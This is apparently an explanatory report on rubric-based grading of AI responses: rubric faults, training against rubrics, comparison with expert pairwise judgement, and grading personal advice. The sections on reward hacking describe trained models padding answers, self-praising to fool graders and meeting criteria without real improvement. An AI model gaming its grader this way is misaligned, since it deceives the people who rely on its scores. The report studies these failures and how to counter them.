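The Snorkel AI researchers tested whether measurements like this can identify what is wrong with a rubric. They took the 60 expert-written rubrics from their study of weights and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduce one type of fault at a time, for example by replacing a precise criterion with a vague one.

For each of eight faults, they damaged half the criteria in each of the 60 rubrics, which gave 480 versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter or three-quarters of the criteria damaged, which added 240. They tested the ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, separately because it changes the points and not the wording.

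GPT-5.5 then made the judgements needed to calculate 17 measurements of each version, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria, the share of criteria central to the task and the amount of duplication. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measurements from the original rubric to identify the fault. On the 480 versions with half their criteria damaged, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time.

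This comparison favors the classifier, which had the undamaged rubric as a reference. On average, deleting criteria shortened the rubrics by 7.3 criteria, duplicating them added 7.3, and merging them removed 3.9. The change in the number of criteria is therefore a strong clue on its own to three of the eight faults. Claude Opus 4.8 also had to judge the 60 original rubrics and could answer "none", which it did for only 18% of them. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%.

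The model's mistakes are a warning for anyone who asks a model to review a rubric. It found every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it labelled misaligned actually were. It didn't recognise any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification.

The classifier mostly confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Merging each pair into a single label raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Adding miscalibrated weighting as a ninth possible answer lowered accuracy to 72.0%.

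Merging criteria raised the measured average relevance of rubrics, because a criterion that covers two requirements seems more relevant to the task than a criterion that covers one. A system that generates rubrics to maximise average relevance would therefore learn to combine requirements in a single criterion.

The experiment has limits. Real rubrics often have several faults at once, and few have the same fault in half their criteria. The experts on the panels were simulated. Three other models reproduced the largest drops in the content validity ratio, but they may have the same weaknesses as GPT-5.5. Above all, an author checking a new rubric has no clean version to compare it with. The method seems most useful for checking revisions, which can be compared with the previous draft.

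The experiment also doesn't measure how much harm a faulty rubric does. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this in *C2*, using 300 difficult pairs of responses. They trained two small models as judges and had them choose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a good one and with a bad one.

| Judge | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
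| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Using a bad rubric was worse than using none. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they distinguished the preferred response from the other, so the good ones were likely to help.

### Training a model against a rubric

Faults matter more when developers use rubrics to train a model. In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model may find a fault that no human reader noticed. Raising the score without improving the response is called **reward hacking**.

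Training against rubrics works, within limits. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote each rubric from a reference answer. Compared with training on a direct rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

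In the best method, however, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, not a weighted yes/no score. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train the models and to grade them on HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The science gain is smaller but more convincing, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

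In a further test, the researchers trained on some HealthBench conversations and evaluated on 1,000 others.

| What the training rewarded | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper says that even the weakest rubric method significantly beats rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A rubric alone or a reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the best method's 12-point gain over direct ratings. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added the rest.

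### How trained models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models not used in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the responses.

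At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that all three models reject}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

With the weak grader, the share of newly gained credit that the model didn't deserve rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277 as training continued. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

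The exploited errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted only some of them. This is the cost of non-atomic criteria.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response implied but never stated.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific point.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Better graders therefore reduce the problem, and clearer criteria should help with any grader.

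Even with a perfect grader, a model can exploit what the rubric leaves out. When the three models used the rubric to judge the strong-grader medical run, they preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
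| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model learned to add material, and its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met 60% of the safety-disclaimer criteria, up from 26%, but 53% of the criteria forbidding particular flaws, down from 59%.

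The judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may have exaggerated their preference for the original model. The responses that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but only because they made more claims overall. The proportion of false claims was no higher. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they trained each model only once.

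Models also learn to add unwanted content. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about what dissolves in acid earns the same 9 points, so the rubric does nothing to discourage padding. The paper also describes models that praise their own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant", which graders often believe.

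In the lending case, a trained model might mention the savings, a smaller loan and written terms in its first paragraph, then ignore all three and tell the user to send the full $5,000.

### Remedies during training

*Rubrics as Rewards* suggests that adding penalties isn't a simple fix. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without negative criteria in the rubrics. The researchers think that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Some of the negative criteria were also confusing. The scoring scheme assumes that meeting a negative criterion means avoiding a flaw, but one published example describes the flaw itself, so a response with that flaw would earn the points.

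An alternative is to write new criteria as the mistakes appear. During training, Rezaei and colleagues compare the current model's responses with those of an earlier version. Another model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria, usually about eight per prompt. This improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics, on a mix of public benchmarks and the researchers' own tests. They also prove that the error in each training step caused by missing criteria is at most proportional to those criteria's total weight, so it makes sense to look for the important omissions first.

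Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, improve the rubric before training starts. They argue that mistakes about the best responses do the most damage. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the rubric score, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 0.9 by a factor $e^{4}$, or about 55, times larger than for one that scores 0.5. A rubric that wrongly gives a mediocre response top marks will therefore make it far more common, but ranking two bad responses in the wrong order has little effect.

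Their method gives a model two strong responses to the same prompt, asks what distinguishes them, and turns the answer into a new or sharper criterion. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table compares models trained with different versions of the rubrics. A win means GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response over Qwen3-8B's.

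| Rubric | Health wins | HealthBench | Finance wins | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of great responses | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on four pairs of great, varied responses | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, which may inflate the wins, but the benchmarks use experts' rubrics and show the same trend. With the first-draft rubrics, performance peaked early and then fell sharply. Refinement delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Even the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong responses only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as wrong.

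Other researchers change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies throughout training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping their original purpose. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults before training begins, so a team could combine it with either method. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the grader so that they can tell when exploitation starts, which helps in testing such remedies.

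Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, add two scores that don't depend on the rubric. One is an overall rating of the response. The other comes from software that checks exact requirements, such as length. When a prompt has requirements of this kind, the combined score is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{overall}}}{2 + \alpha}$$

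where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the overall rating. Training on this score raised the average results of four models on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The overall rating should penalise bloated answers that satisfy every criterion. Weng and colleagues reduce its weight as training goes on, however, which seems the wrong way round if exploitation builds up over time.

For now, a sensible precaution is to have people or a separate model periodically compare new responses with earlier ones, without the rubric, and to stop training when they no longer prefer the new ones.

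### Four checks, cheapest first

A rubric's author can check for overlap in a few minutes by asking, for each criterion, whether the rubric would still test the same things without it. Listing everything the user asked for at the same time is also worthwhile, to check that each request has a criterion.

A rubric's author can test it by grading a response that touches on every criterion but gives poor advice. For the lending rubric, the response could say that the loan would use most of the savings, mention a smaller loan and written terms, include a short message to the brother, and then tell the user to send the full $5,000 today. This response would earn all 30 points.

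**Grading a good answer that takes an unusual approach can reveal faults in a rubric.** Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the rubric writes the answer. Suppose they suggest giving the brother $1,000 as a gift, explain why the rest of the savings should stay untouched, and include a short, kind message. The answer loses 5 points for omitting repayment terms, which a gift doesn't need.

| Answer | Original rubric | Repaired rubric |
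|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything, advises badly | 30/30 = 100% | 22/30 = 73% |
| Suggests a $1,000 gift | 25/30 = 83% | 30/30 = 100% |

The original rubric gives the worse answer the higher score. The corrected rubric subtracts 8 points if a response recommends the full loan without saying how the user would pay for an emergency. A response now also meets the criterion on written terms by giving any advice that prevents a later dispute about repayment, such as making the money a gift.

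**Some criteria are passed by every response or failed by every response.** Finding them takes the most work, because it requires responses from several models and a verdict on every criterion for each response. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses $v(1-v)$ to measure how well a criterion separates responses, where $v$ is the share that meet it. The value is 0.25 when half of them pass, and 0 when all pass or all fail. A high value doesn't make a criterion good, since reversing every verdict gives the same value, and a criterion about something as minor as headings could also reach 0.25.

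A value of zero isn't always a reason to delete a criterion, because a required criterion should stay even if every response meets it. A criterion that every response fails is more suspicious. It may identify a weakness that all the models share, or it may require something no sensible adviser would say. The author should show it to a second expert before attributing the failures to the models.

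## How rubric scores compare with experts' overall judgement

A rubric can pass every check in the previous section and still rank responses differently from an expert who judges them as a whole. In the lending case, response Y ignores the savings and scores 21 points, while response X considers them and scores 20. A financial planner might well prefer X.

That choice wouldn't prove the rubric wrong unless we assume that the planner's overall judgement is the right measure of quality. Checking the planner against the rubric would likewise assume that the listed criteria are the right measure. Yang and colleagues argue in *JudgmentBench* that each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can be a neutral standard for judging the other.

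### Three indirect tests

Researchers work around this problem in three ways. Some measure how well graders agree with each other under each method, but graders can agree closely under either method and still be wrong.

Other studies check a grading method against an outcome outside the grading. If a question has a known answer, for example, a good method should rank a correct response above an incorrect one. Legal and personal advice rarely has such a clear outcome to check against. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts were against it, and a man might repay a loan that his sibling was foolish to give him.

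The remaining approach is to deliberately produce better and worse responses, then check which method ranks them in the intended order. This avoids the circularity, but the result depends on how the researchers made the responses differ. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark of audio descriptions that help blind and low-vision students follow lectures, used 250 pairs in which one description had a deliberate defect. It reports that its rubric identified the defect in over 85% of pairs for five types of defect, but in only 62.1% for repetition. This kind of test favours rubrics because researchers can write a criterion for any defect they can introduce.

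### How JudgmentBench compared the methods

Yang and colleagues, from Stanford University, Snorkel AI and Harvey, published *JudgmentBench* in May 2026 and revised it in November. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, such as drafting counter-arguments to an opponent's brief, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write the responses. In the instructions for each response, they set six qualities to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The qualities were analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

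The researchers wanted differences that a careful reader could see but that weren't obvious. When GPT-5.4 compared sample pairs, it preferred excellent to good 69% of the time, and good to intermediate 67% of the time.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three responses, one at each level, and either scored them with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody used both on the same task. Yang and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the same experts judged the same items both ways, but corrected this in the revision. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

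| Measure | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of judgements that ranked the higher-level response first, with a tied rubric score counting as half. Comparisons were more accurate on both measures, by margins too large to attribute to chance, and took less than half the time.

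### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The comparisons are far ahead in the first row of the table and modestly ahead in the second. The win rate is based on individual judgements, whereas the rank correlation is calculated after combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels. With only three levels, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing the order lowers it to -1.

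Pooling can turn a weak signal into a strong one. On average, 17 lawyers compared any two levels on a given task. If each had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better response, independently of the others, the chance that most of them would be right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

The actual pooled comparisons came close to this, ranking the higher level first on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the two levels compared. For a win rate of 54.2%, the same calculation gives only 64%, and the pooled rubric results were slightly lower, at 53% to 60%. Adding more lawyers wouldn't necessarily improve the rubric results, because the average score converges on whatever the rubric measures, which may not be the intended quality.

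The 0.908 is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust one lawyer. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the responses. The win rate is more useful to a team that can afford only one expert per pair.

The rubric scores carried so little information because most criteria did not separate responses at different levels, and the rest nearly cancelled out. When Yang and colleagues compared responses at different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate responses, the excellent response earned more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

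### How much of the preference is for length

The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, and excellent responses were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that always chose the longer response would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so matching that order is weak evidence of good judgement.

To investigate, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent response and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the target for the rewrite was 2,600. On these pairs, the share of choices favouring the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

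A simple model divides the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that comes from everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. About 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance is therefore associated with length, with an uncertainty range of roughly 44% to 94%. For two responses of equal length, the model predicts a win rate of 57.0%, a little above the rubrics' 54.2%. However, those two figures come from different samples, and the researchers didn't test how reversing the lengths would affect rubric scores.

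A preference for length is also not always a bias. A longer legal response may cover more exceptions, and rewriting a weak response at greater length may have improved it. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. But the lawyers' speed suggests that some were skimming. Half the original pairs differed by about 600 words or more, and reading the extra words alone would take most people a couple of minutes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring longer responses may explain part of the time saved.

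Length may matter less when the grader has an answer to check against. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models answer and grade 24 open-ended exam questions, and found no sign that the graders favoured longer answers. The graders' consistency seems to have depended mostly on the official answers. On a subset of 12 questions, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, while removing both made the graders much less consistent. The study had no human graders, and its findings may not apply to questions without an official answer, such as one about lending to a brother.

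### Whether the rubrics had a fair test

In *JudgmentBench*, all six qualities rise and fall together. Nagl objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that a rubric should detect those differences. Yang and colleagues partly answer this by testing mixed responses, written to instructions that might ask for excellent analysis but only intermediate precision. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of these responses. Its win rate was 0.58 with comparisons and 0.45 with rubrics, a gap similar to the one on the original responses. No lawyers judged the mixed responses, so it is still unclear whether the result holds for people.

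The study also tested only one set of rubrics, and some of them are very short. Seven of the 16 rubrics for transactional work (deals and contracts) have six criteria or fewer, and one has only two, which is hardly enough to separate three levels of quality. Every litigation rubric has at least eight. The lawyers' rubric scores correlated with the intended order at 0.429 on litigation tasks and -0.094 on transactional ones. This difference suggests that fuller rubrics could have done better, though rubric length may not be the cause.

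The content of the criteria probably mattered too. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. About 80% of these matched one of the six qualities, and most of those matched completeness, so a response with better judgement or more nuance had few ways to earn extra points.

Penalties were another possible cause, so the researchers removed them and recalculated the scores. The table shows how often the higher level had the higher average score on a task.

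| Levels compared | Lawyers' rubric scores | Without penalties | GPT-5.4's rubric scores | Without penalties | GPT-5.4's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 60% | 63% | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Excellent and good | 53% | 53% | 23% | 57% | 57% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 57% | 63% | 37% | 83% | 70% |

Removing penalties helped GPT-5.4 much more than it helped the lawyers, who barely improved. Without penalties, GPT-5.4's rubric scores were right 71% of the time on average, as often as its comparisons were.

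GPT-5.4 was instructed to deduct points for every occurrence of a flaw, which gives a long response more chances to lose points. Excellent responses earned more points on average than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but they also lost more (3.0 versus 1.9). A yes/no negative criterion should reduce this problem because it subtracts its points only once.

With the penalties included, all eight model graders in the study did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics. The gap between that 0.890 and the lawyers' 0.669 could simply come from Opus 4.8 favoring long responses more than the lawyers do, since the researchers reversed the lengths only for people.

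### What experts recognise but can't list

The strongest argument for overall judgement is still that experts recognise qualities, such as tact, that they can't list in advance. Yang and colleagues support this argument with education research, including Royce Sadler's 2009 paper on preset criteria. They also cite Alastair Pollitt's 2012 paper on comparative judgement, which supports the related point that complex work doesn't always divide neatly into separate criteria.

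A simpler explanation is that comparing two things is easier than scoring one. *JudgmentBench* can't separate the two explanations, but its breakdown by experience fits the simpler one better. If unspoken expertise were the main reason for the result, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from comparing, but they gained the least. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of 0.557 with comparisons and 0.506 with rubrics, while those with four to seven years had 0.743 and 0.555. However, the senior group had only seven members, and they may just have disagreed with Claude's idea of an excellent response.

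Better evidence for unspoken expertise comes from art. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories. Five experts judged each category, both by rating every painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing paintings in pairs. Their agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. The gap tended to be wider for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, where unspoken expertise should matter most. However, the result may not apply to yes/no criteria, because the experts rated on a five-point scale.

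Nagl describes a case in which grading by criteria missed fundamental errors. A model grader, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish exam in public procurement law, gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three because of those errors. The discrepancy may be due as much to the grader as to the criteria. A rubric with required criteria might have caught the errors, but only if its author had thought to cover them.

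### What a preference leaves out

A rubric's main advantage is that it shows a developer what to fix. If two responses are graded on the same criteria, the verdicts also show which one scores higher. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two responses doesn't show which criteria either one met.

Rubrics are also easier to audit and reuse. Someone who thinks a score is unfair can challenge a single verdict, and a team can score a new model without regrading the old ones. Nagl prefers rubrics for exams partly because candidates are entitled to reasons for their grades, and a grade shouldn't depend on who else took the exam.

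Experts' preferences are also a somewhat inconsistent standard. When three physicians chose the better of two medical answers for *ClinAlign* (2026), they were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The physicians agreed with users' original preferences only 60% to 64% of the time, perhaps partly because patients and doctors value different things.

### Where rubrics do better

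Comparisons do not outperform rubrics in every study. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on AI-written feedback on school essays. The two pieces of feedback in each of its 136 pairs were within 10% of each other in length, which removes most of the length cue that complicates *JudgmentBench*. Two people judged every pair and discussed disagreements until they agreed. GPT-5.5 then graded the same pairs, once by comparing the two pieces directly and once with 166 equally weighted yes/no criteria written for eight essay topics.

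The rubric was a better guide to people's overall judgement here than direct comparison. Its criteria matched the human consensus on 125 pairs (91.9%), compared with 107 (78.7%) for direct comparison. The two judges were engineers familiar with the essay collection, not teachers, so this is weaker evidence about expert judgement. The criteria had also been revised repeatedly by five models and by people, so they were more carefully prepared than most rubrics.

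Rubrics also did well on US law exams. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four exams, and its scores had a correlation of up to 0.93 with the professors' grades with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without guidance. According to Nagl, comparing the scripts in pairs with the rubric was no better than grading them separately. However, the rubrics came from the professors, who probably used them to set the grades, and this would explain some of the agreement.

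Together with *JudgmentBench*, these results suggest that rubric quality matters more than the choice of method. A rubric written carefully around what separates good responses from bad ones can beat a direct comparison, while a thin one can do little better than chance.

### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine a rubric with pairwise comparison is to compare two responses on each criterion. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested this on people's preferences between pieces of code. Scoring each response separately against a generated rubric predicted the preferred one only 47.5% to 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A judge that compared the two on each criterion reached 61.8%, slightly above the 60.4% for direct comparison without criteria. Removing criteria whose verdicts changed with the order of the responses, along with other improvements, raised accuracy to 66.3%. However, comparing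 responses doesn't show whether either one is acceptable by itself, as scoring them separately can.

Zhao and colleagues keep a fixed scale by using each method for what it does best. The comparisons put the paintings in order, which gives each one a position $q$. The researchers then choose the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most, and use these as anchors to convert positions into scores from 1 to 5:

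$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are chosen to make the anchors' scores as close as possible to their ratings. A team grading advice could do something similar, using as anchors a few responses that experts agree are acceptable or unacceptable.

Preferences can also correct a rubric's weights. If experts consistently prefer response X to response Y, the savings criterion must be worth more than the smaller loan and the written terms together, which is more than 10 points. The lending rubric gives it 9. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, a benchmark of AI-written literature reviews, apply the same reasoning to many pairs at once:

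$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w \ge 0}\; \sum_{i \text{ beats } j} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_i - x_j)}} \;-\; \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

$x_i$ lists review $i$'s scores on each quality, and $w$ lists the weights. The sum is largest when the preferred review in each pair also has the higher weighted score, and the last term stops the weights from growing too large. Guo and colleagues took the preferences from Gemini 3 Pro and checked the resulting rubric against 30 subject experts. Weights fitted to a model's preferences reflect that model's biases, including any bias toward longer reviews.

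A small team can get much of the benefit without any fitting. Two or three experts can compare about 20 pairs of responses of similar length before they see the rubric. The team can then look for pairs where the response the experts preferred has the lower rubric score. Asking the experts to explain those choices may reveal a missing criterion or a wrong weight. Sometimes an expert will reread the pair and decide that the rubric's ranking was right.

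## Grading personal advice

With personal advice, even a careful expert may be unable to tell which response is better, because that depends on who is asking. One user in the lending conversation might have a brother who helped them a great deal in harder times. Another might have already lent their brother money twice and never been repaid. Both could send the same three messages, but the first would probably want a plan for lending safely, while the second would probably want a kind but firm way to refuse.

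The outcome is also known only long after the response is graded. Even if the brother repays on time, lending him the money may have been a good decision or just a lucky one, and the user may not know for years how the loan affected the relationship. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the criteria without this information.

### Grading the choice or the care behind it

An objective criterion can still contain its author's values. Suppose the author adds the criterion "recommends not lending", worth 8 points. It passes most of the usual tests for a good criterion, since it is atomic and self-contained, and two graders would nearly always agree on whether a response meets it. But it holds every response to the author's own view that savings matter more than helping a brother. A response that recommends a loan and explains how to make it safe could score at most 30 out of 38, or 79%.

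A1 is different because it tests whether the response takes account of a fact the user stated. A response can discuss the savings and still recommend the loan. A1 also involves a value judgment, since its author assumes people want to hear about a risk to their emergency money. That assumption is much easier to defend, because a user who doesn't care about the risk loses only the time it takes to read a sentence.

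N2 is harder to defend. It deducts 4 points from a response that says relatives owe each other money, although many people believe that, possibly including this user. A fairer version would penalise a response for presenting any view of family duty as fact.

Weights also depend on values. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out that if a rubric doesn't set priorities between its criteria, many weightings are consistent with it, and these can rank different responses first. Exact weights remove the ambiguity, but the rubric's author then sets the priorities for the user. Response X, which addresses the savings, outscores response Y only if the savings criterion is worth more than 10 points, and a user with a secure job and generous parents might reasonably give it 6.

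Vague words leave a similar choice to the grader. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that people can legitimately disagree about what counts as "harmful", but a model grader must choose one interpretation to reach a verdict. If a criterion about lending requires advice that "respects the relationship", one reader will take that to mean refusing honestly, and another will take it to mean not turning a brother away. The grader may apply one reading so consistently that nobody notices the other.

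### What two benchmarks leave out

One response to these problems is to grade only the parts of advice that have firmer answers. *HelpBench*, created by researchers who each had more than ten years' experience in privacy, safety and security, assigns its criteria 5, 3, 2 or 1 points but leaves relationship advice ungraded.

That limit is sensible for a team of security experts, but people's security problems can also be personal. Suppose a user's sister keeps reading their email, and the user asks how to lock her out and how to tell her. A response could correctly explain how to secure the account but supply a cruel message to the sister, and it would lose no points on the factual criteria.

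*HelpBench* grades how advice comes across by including the same criteria in every rubric, covering qualities such as tone, simplicity and relevance. Its model grader was less accurate on these criteria. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the researchers' scores, compared with 0.96 on the factual criteria.

In LifeSearch, by contrast, Wang and colleagues label each criterion objective or subjective and tell annotators to prefer objective ones. They allow subjective criteria only when unavoidable, and only for optional aspects of the response. A criterion that names a particular product or place as an example is also optional, unless the user asked for that product or place. These rules probably help experts agree. Two or three experts separately judged each of 402 criteria, with an average kappa of 0.715.

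The drawback is that the LifeSearch guidelines make subjective qualities optional even when they are essential. People may disagree about whether the message to the brother sounds loving or cold, but its tone could determine whether the two are still speaking next month.

Wang and colleagues also had people rank 210 reports written by seven AI agents. The resulting order of the agents was close to the rubric's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, people were told to rank the reports by factual accuracy, completeness and formatting, so the study shows that the rubric tracks those qualities, but not whether the advice suited the person who wanted it.

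Another gap is that the test has no user to answer questions. Some agents asked one instead of starting their research, so the run could end without a report. That is a fair way to test an agent that works alone, but a friend who was asked about a $5,000 loan would probably start with a question.

### How far experts agree about advice

*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, shows which qualities of advice are hardest to agree on. It tested an AI system that gives lifestyle advice to people living with cancer or its after-effects, based on their diaries of sleep, mood and activity. Six cancer information specialists rated 50 replies from 1 to 5, with two specialists rating each reply. Separately, 19 users of the diary app each rated a reply about themselves.

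The researchers measured the specialists' agreement with **Krippendorff's alpha**, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the replies. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

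| Quality | Alpha | Specialists' average | Users' average | Typical gap between two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.602 | 4.02 | not asked | 0.7 points |
| Length | 0.272 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.7 points |
| Tone | 0.150 | 3.73 | 4.32 | 1.0 points |

The last column is this report's estimate from the paper's published averages and spreads, assuming the version of alpha that uses squared differences. It suggests that the specialists disagreed about length no more than about correctness. Alpha is low for length mainly because nearly all the ratings were close to 4, so randomly shuffling them would also produce little disagreement. The disagreement about tone looks more real. About a quarter of the specialists' written remarks raised concerns about tone and language, such as condescending or unsympathetic advice, or too many exclamation marks.

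Users liked the tone more than the specialists did, though the two groups probably rated different replies. If a rubric's author had to choose between the two groups' opinions of tone, it isn't obvious that they should side with the specialists.

A fixed list of criteria can miss problems specific to one user. One user complained about a reply that suggested seeking help from friends and family, because this user found social contact tiring and wanted to avoid burdening people. The reply would have met a seemingly uncontroversial criterion such as "encourages the user to seek social support". The specialists couldn't have spotted the problem, because for privacy reasons they didn't see the diaries.

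Model graders may miss such things too. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that they agree closely with people on factual questions. On questions that call for advice, the graders give too little weight to whether users can get and afford the recommended help, how vulnerable they are and whether they need reassurance. The paper illustrates this with only a handful of questions, but rubric writers could use the list as a reminder of what their criteria should cover.

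### Whether this user got what they needed

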